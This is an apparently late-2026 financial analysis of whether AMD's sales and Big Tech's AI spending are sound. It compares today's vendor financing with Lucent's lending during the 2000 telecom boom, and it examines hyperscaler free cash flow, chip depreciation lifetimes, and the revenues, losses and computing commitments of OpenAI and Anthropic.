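Warrants use no cash, so they cannot explain why AMD's free cash flow fell by almost two-thirds in a year. It was about $1.5 billion, or 17% of revenue, in the third quarter of 2025, a record at the time. A year later it was about $550 million, or 4% of revenue. The decline came after the first quarter of 2026, when AMD set another quarterly record.

AMD made $3.47 billion in adjusted profit in the third quarter but turned only about 16 cents of each dollar into free cash. A gap like this matters when investors suspect that a company is propping up its own sales. If customers pay late or never pay, a company can report healthy revenue and profit for several quarters without receiving the cash.

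AMD says it is building inventory for the Helios launch. It has to pay for wafers, high-bandwidth memory and other parts months before it can deliver a finished rack and collect the money. Inventory had reached $11.5 billion, and 东方财富网 reports that building up supplies would continue to use cash.

The numbers fit that explanation quite well. Inventory grew by 57% from about $7.3 billion a year earlier, faster than revenue, but AMD also forecast much higher sales for the next quarter than it had a year earlier. If it sells $17 billion of products at a 55% gross margin, they will cost about $7.7 billion to make, and the inventory would last about 1.5 quarters at that rate. The same calculation for the autumn of 2025, using AMD's forecast at the time, gives about 1.7 quarters, so inventory had fallen slightly relative to expected sales.

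That comparison depends on the forecast being accurate. If customers bought just $13 billion of products in the fourth quarter, the same stock would last nearly two quarters, and some of it would be accelerators that newer models will soon replace. Before a launch, a company's accounts look similar whether its chips are about to sell well or be left unsold.

The money customers owe AMD for chips already delivered would be a better test of circular financing than inventory. If AMD were letting weak customers pay late to keep its sales up, those unpaid bills would grow faster than revenue. An inventory build-up can lead to large losses later, but it cannot have inflated the sales AMD reported on 3 November, because AMD has not yet counted unsold stock as revenue.

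### Telecom lending around 2000

Critics of AI deals often compare them with the telecoms boom, when equipment makers lent their customers the money to buy equipment. Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by the autumn of 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that connected office buildings by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million.

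Lucent could record a sale when it delivered equipment, even though it had lent the customer the money to buy it and might not be repaid. When customers failed, Lucent lost their future orders and the money they owed for equipment it had already delivered. Secondhand equipment from bankrupt networks then competed with new products.

The warrants do not expose AMD to the same loss. If OpenAI took 1 gigawatt of accelerators and then ran out of money, AMD would have received about $17 billion and issued perhaps a sixth of the warrant shares, and it would never have to issue the rest. It would have no loan to write off, as long as OpenAI or its cloud provider had paid on delivery. The Crusoe guarantee is much closer to what Lucent did, but it is less than 1% of AMD's annual revenue.

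AMD would still lose the sales of the later gigawatts, and by then it might have bought memory and reserved manufacturing capacity for them. Cisco had a similar problem in 2001, when its unsold inventory was a much bigger problem than its loans. AMD would struggle to find another buyer for OpenAI's racks if several customers ran short of money at once, as the telephone companies did.

The warrants are also weaker than Lucent's loans in one way, because their value depends on AMD's share price. A $2 billion loan buys $2 billion of equipment whatever happens to the lender's shares. OpenAI's 160 million AMD shares would have been worth about $94 billion on 12 November 2026, but only about $65 billion by 25 November. A steep fall in AI stocks would make it harder for OpenAI to raise money and put AMD's share-price targets further out of reach. OpenAI and Meta would then have less reason to buy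 the ten gigawatts they have not committed to, just when AMD most needed the orders.

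## The case that AMD's customers may not earn back what they spend

Suppose every customer paid AMD's full price with its own money and got no shares in return. AMD's sales would still not show that the chips earn their buyers a profit. The sceptics' central argument has three steps:

1. AMD's revenue is a cost to its customers.
2. Customers can bear that cost for years, out of savings, profits from older businesses, loans or new shares, before anyone knows whether the chips will earn it back.
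3. AMD's sales can therefore grow strongly whether or not the spending pays, so strong sales cannot show that it does.

The first step is basic accounting, and the customers' accounts for 2026 support the second. The conclusion is slightly too strong if it means that sales are no evidence at all about returns. The executives who buy the chips can see how much of their computing capacity their own customers are using and at what price, and they would be unlikely to keep doubling their orders while data centers stood idle. But they could all be too optimistic at once, as telephone companies were in 2000, or be buying because they fear falling behind competitors.

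Sceptics in late 2026 mostly complained that the spending was using up the companies' money before anyone could tell whether it would pay off, though few said they knew it would fail. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, wrote that the health of the AI boom "depends on the continued kindness of capital markets". Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, accused the largest technology companies of "writing checks their operations alone cannot cover". In February, according to Fortune (2026), the analyst Gil Luria had described shareholders' complaint to the companies as "you're taking all your cash and all your cash flow and investing it". The research firm Gartner went further and warned that much of the spending may never pay off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*.

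### Where the customers' money comes from

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). To meet their plans for the year, they had to spend about as much again in the fourth quarter.

The table combines Fitzgerald's list of the companies' plans with third-quarter results from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on their earnings. Microsoft's cloud figure covers only Azure.

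| | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 | Cloud revenue, Q3 | Cloud growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion | +39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | +103% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | +48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | | |

The four companies' combined free cash flow was about minus $26 billion, so Ehsan's accusation fits them as a group. Microsoft still had a lot of cash left over, partly because it spent about $5 billion less than planned when outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late. It will presumably have to pay for that capacity once it arrives.

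Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. A $5.2 billion European Union fine accounted for more than half of the $9.1 billion shortfall, but free cash flow would have been negative without it. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, over four times the shortfall. It was probably preparing for 2027, when it expects capital spending of more than $300 billion, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), a Chinese analysis of its results.

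Meta had free cash flow of $10.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Its operating profit fell 37%, mostly because of $9.9 billion in legal costs. 王 calculates that profit would have risen about 11% without those costs, much less than the 26% rise in revenue. Phillips points out that Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it is in no danger of running out of money soon. Meta is also creating a new class of shares that it could sell to raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

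These companies can afford to keep buying chips through 2027, even if the returns are poor. S&P Global Ratings, which assesses borrowers' ability to repay, expects six of the largest data-center operators to have negative free cash flow as a group in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029, according to 王. If that is right, AMD could meet all its 2027 targets while its customers are still spending more than they take in.

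Oracle is less able to absorb poor returns on its spending. It was the first large technology company whose AI data centers turned its free cash flow negative, and it expects to be positive again in 2028. It owed more than $100 billion by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise another $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it by borrowing. Oracle now wants its suppliers to provide financing and its customers to pay in advance so that it has to find less money itself at the start of a project, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Oracle is one of the first users of AMD's Helios racks, and AMD would take on some of Oracle's risk if it agreed to wait for payment.

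### More than $3 trillion of promises

By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc reports. About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases that have not started, and $1.9 trillion is for other commitments, such as orders for equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier and about twice its current annual revenue. Meta had committed more than $800 billion, about three years of revenue.

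The total is a poor guide to how much these companies will spend on AI in any one year. Some leases run for 30 years, and the count includes consumer hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. It also leaves out debt and leases already in force. In August, Morgan Stanley made a similar count for seven companies and found roughly $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, on top of about $770 billion of debt and leases on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

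Commitments such as 30-year building leases make it harder for AMD's customers to stop spending if returns disappoint, but they don't oblige those customers to keep buying chips. A tenant owes rent even if it puts no new chips in the building. A company that needed to save money quickly would find it easier to cancel next year's chip purchases than a long lease, so AMD's sales could fall much faster than its customers' total spending.

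### What the equipment has to earn

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of AI equipment that lasts five years and wants to earn 10% a year on its money. The equipment has to bring in $2.64 billion a year on top of the cost of power and staff. In the first year, $1 billion is the 10% return, and the other $1.64 billion recovers part of the purchase price. That leaves $8.36 billion to recover, so the return falls to $836 million in the second year and more of the income goes towards the purchase price. By the end of the fifth year, the company has recovered the full $10 billion.

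The general formula, for a required return *r* and a life of *n* years, is:

annual income = cost × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

If the equipment lasts only three years, the same purchase has to bring in $4.02 billion a year, 52% more. The table also shows depreciation, the part of the purchase price that accountants deduct from profit each year, assuming equal deductions and no resale value.

| Useful life | Income needed each year for a 10% return | Depreciation each year |
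|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.02 billion | $3.33 billion |
| 5 years | $2.64 billion | $2.00 billion |
| 6 years | $2.30 billion | $1.67 billion |

These figures hold only if the equipment earns the same amount every year. Chips usually rent for less as they age, so the equipment has to earn more in its early years. If income fell by 20% a year, equipment with a five-year life would need to earn about $3.77 billion in its first year to make the same return.

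In their accounts, the companies generally assume that servers last five to six years. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic for AI equipment. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

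Accelerators can work for much longer than three years, so the dispute is mostly about when they stop being worth running. 王 notes that each generation tends to be much faster and more energy-efficient than the last. A data center with a limited power supply may want to replace a chip that still makes money, because a new one could earn more from the same electricity. But if computing is scarce, customers will rent old chips too. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in late 2025 that when a contract for some of its three-year-old Nvidia chips ended, it rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

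Computing was evidently still scarce in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This scarcity helps owners of older accelerators and suggests that a three-year life is too pessimistic for chips bought recently. It is weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026, which in 2029 will compete with all the capacity that companies have now promised to build.

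AMD's growth adds to this uncertainty. If AMD and Nvidia deliver much better accelerators in much larger numbers every year, last year's chips will lose value sooner. The growth that AMD's shareholders welcome can therefore make its customers' existing equipment less profitable.

### Cloud sales

The three big cloud businesses provide the best evidence that the spending is already earning something. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, and Alphabet's made $11.1 billion, a margin of 36%. Both figures are after depreciation, so these businesses were covering the cost of the equipment in use, provided it lasts as long as the companies assume. Equipment still under construction had not yet reduced profit.

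A rough calculation shows how much depends on those assumptions. The growth rates in the table imply that the three companies' quarterly cloud revenue rose by about $39 billion in a year, or $157 billion at an annual rate. The companies planned about $590 billion of capital spending for 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data center's cost. Because Amazon also builds warehouses, this calculation assumes that $400 billion of the planned spending buys AI equipment. To return 10%, that equipment would have to bring in about $106 billion a year if it lasts five years and $161 billion if it lasts three.

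If cloud revenue rises by another $157 billion in the following year, it would cover the five-year amount and leave about $50 billion for power, staff and buildings. It would fall slightly short of the three-year amount, even before those other costs. This calculation slightly understates the companies' return, since they also use the equipment to improve search, advertising and office software. But part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling its own AI chips to outside customers, and Google's data centers did not earn that revenue.

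The companies say they could sell more computing. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described extraordinary demand from AI laboratories, banks and other businesses, according to 凤凰AI研究院. Microsoft expected Azure to grow by 49% to 50% in the next quarter, slightly faster than in the last one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, compared the AI build-out to Amazon's early cloud business, in which the company invested for years before demand caught up, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. That business now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The comparison is a fair reply to investors who want quick returns, but the first build-out cost so much less that Amazon could easily have survived its failure.

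Cloud companies also have contracts for future sales, which directly address the fear that nobody will want their capacity. Microsoft's commercial customers had signed for $677 billion of services that it had not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier. But OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of signed orders at Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Ookla*, a post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog. Whether the cloud companies earn back what they spend on chips therefore depends heavily on whether those two customers can pay their bills.

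### OpenAI and Anthropic

When Anthropic rents computing from Google, Google reports cloud revenue and Anthropic reports a cost of the same size. Anthropic has to get that money from people who use its models or from investors. Only the money from users shows that somebody finds the computing worth its price.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances differ a great deal. Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed with the US securities regulator before it went public in November. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, mainly *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The figures for OpenAI's commitments come from *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026).

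| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | about $750 billion through 2030 | $895.4 billion through 2045 |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales.

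OpenAI has long lost money. In 2025 it lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the AI critic Zitron (2026) uses audited documents to put the loss at about $38.5 billion. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one is the operating loss ($34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue), while the larger one must include other items, such as changes in the value of financial obligations.

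OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, assuming its revenue triples to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and OpenAI spent as much as planned, it would need about $75 billion in 2027. By early December it was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round, which would cover about six months of the cash it expects to use in 2027. AMD's targets for 2027 depend a good deal on OpenAI, so it is realistic to fear that OpenAI might want the chips but be unable to finance them.

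Anthropic is much stronger evidence against the sceptics. Its revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, according to Tully, but by the second quarter of 2026 it took in about $2.08. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its customers, not its investors, had therefore paid for most of its computing.

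In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss, mainly because of the expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million from the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had also cut prices aggressively. If competition keeps pushing prices down, AI could become extremely useful to its buyers while the companies that provide it earn poor returns.

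Anthropic's future costs are also far larger than its present ones. It must pay $447.5 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That leaves about $378 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. To maintain the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $240 billion, three and a half times its third-quarter rate. It has recently grown much faster than it would need to, but it tells investors in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

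Anthropic would also have trouble getting out of its computing contracts. Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion of computing deals described in its first filing were non-cancellable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments falls outside the stated total. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told clients that Anthropic had used capital efficiently so far, but this "will be tested in coming quarters" as it takes direct control of more of its computing.

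Anthropic can at least pay its bills for the next year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina puts the amount raised at more than $100 billion. Even with the lower figure, Anthropic has more than three times what it has committed to pay by September 2027. If its growth stopped, the effect might not appear in its suppliers' sales for a year or two.

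OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to become much larger to justify the whole build-out. In 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that data-center construction would require $2 trillion of annual AI revenue by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. The two companies together were taking in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. Other companies' AI sales also count toward the $2 trillion, but spending plans have grown considerably since Bain made its estimate.

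That revenue ultimately has to come from users who gain enough from AI to keep paying for it. Their purchases suggest that many do. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year by September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had the year before. But some of them may still be experimenting, and more activity does not always lead to more finished work. In a 2026 study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A 30% increase in releases could easily be worth the price of the tools. But AI companies charge largely by the amount of text and code their models process, so their revenue can grow much faster than the benefit to their customers, who may eventually cut back.
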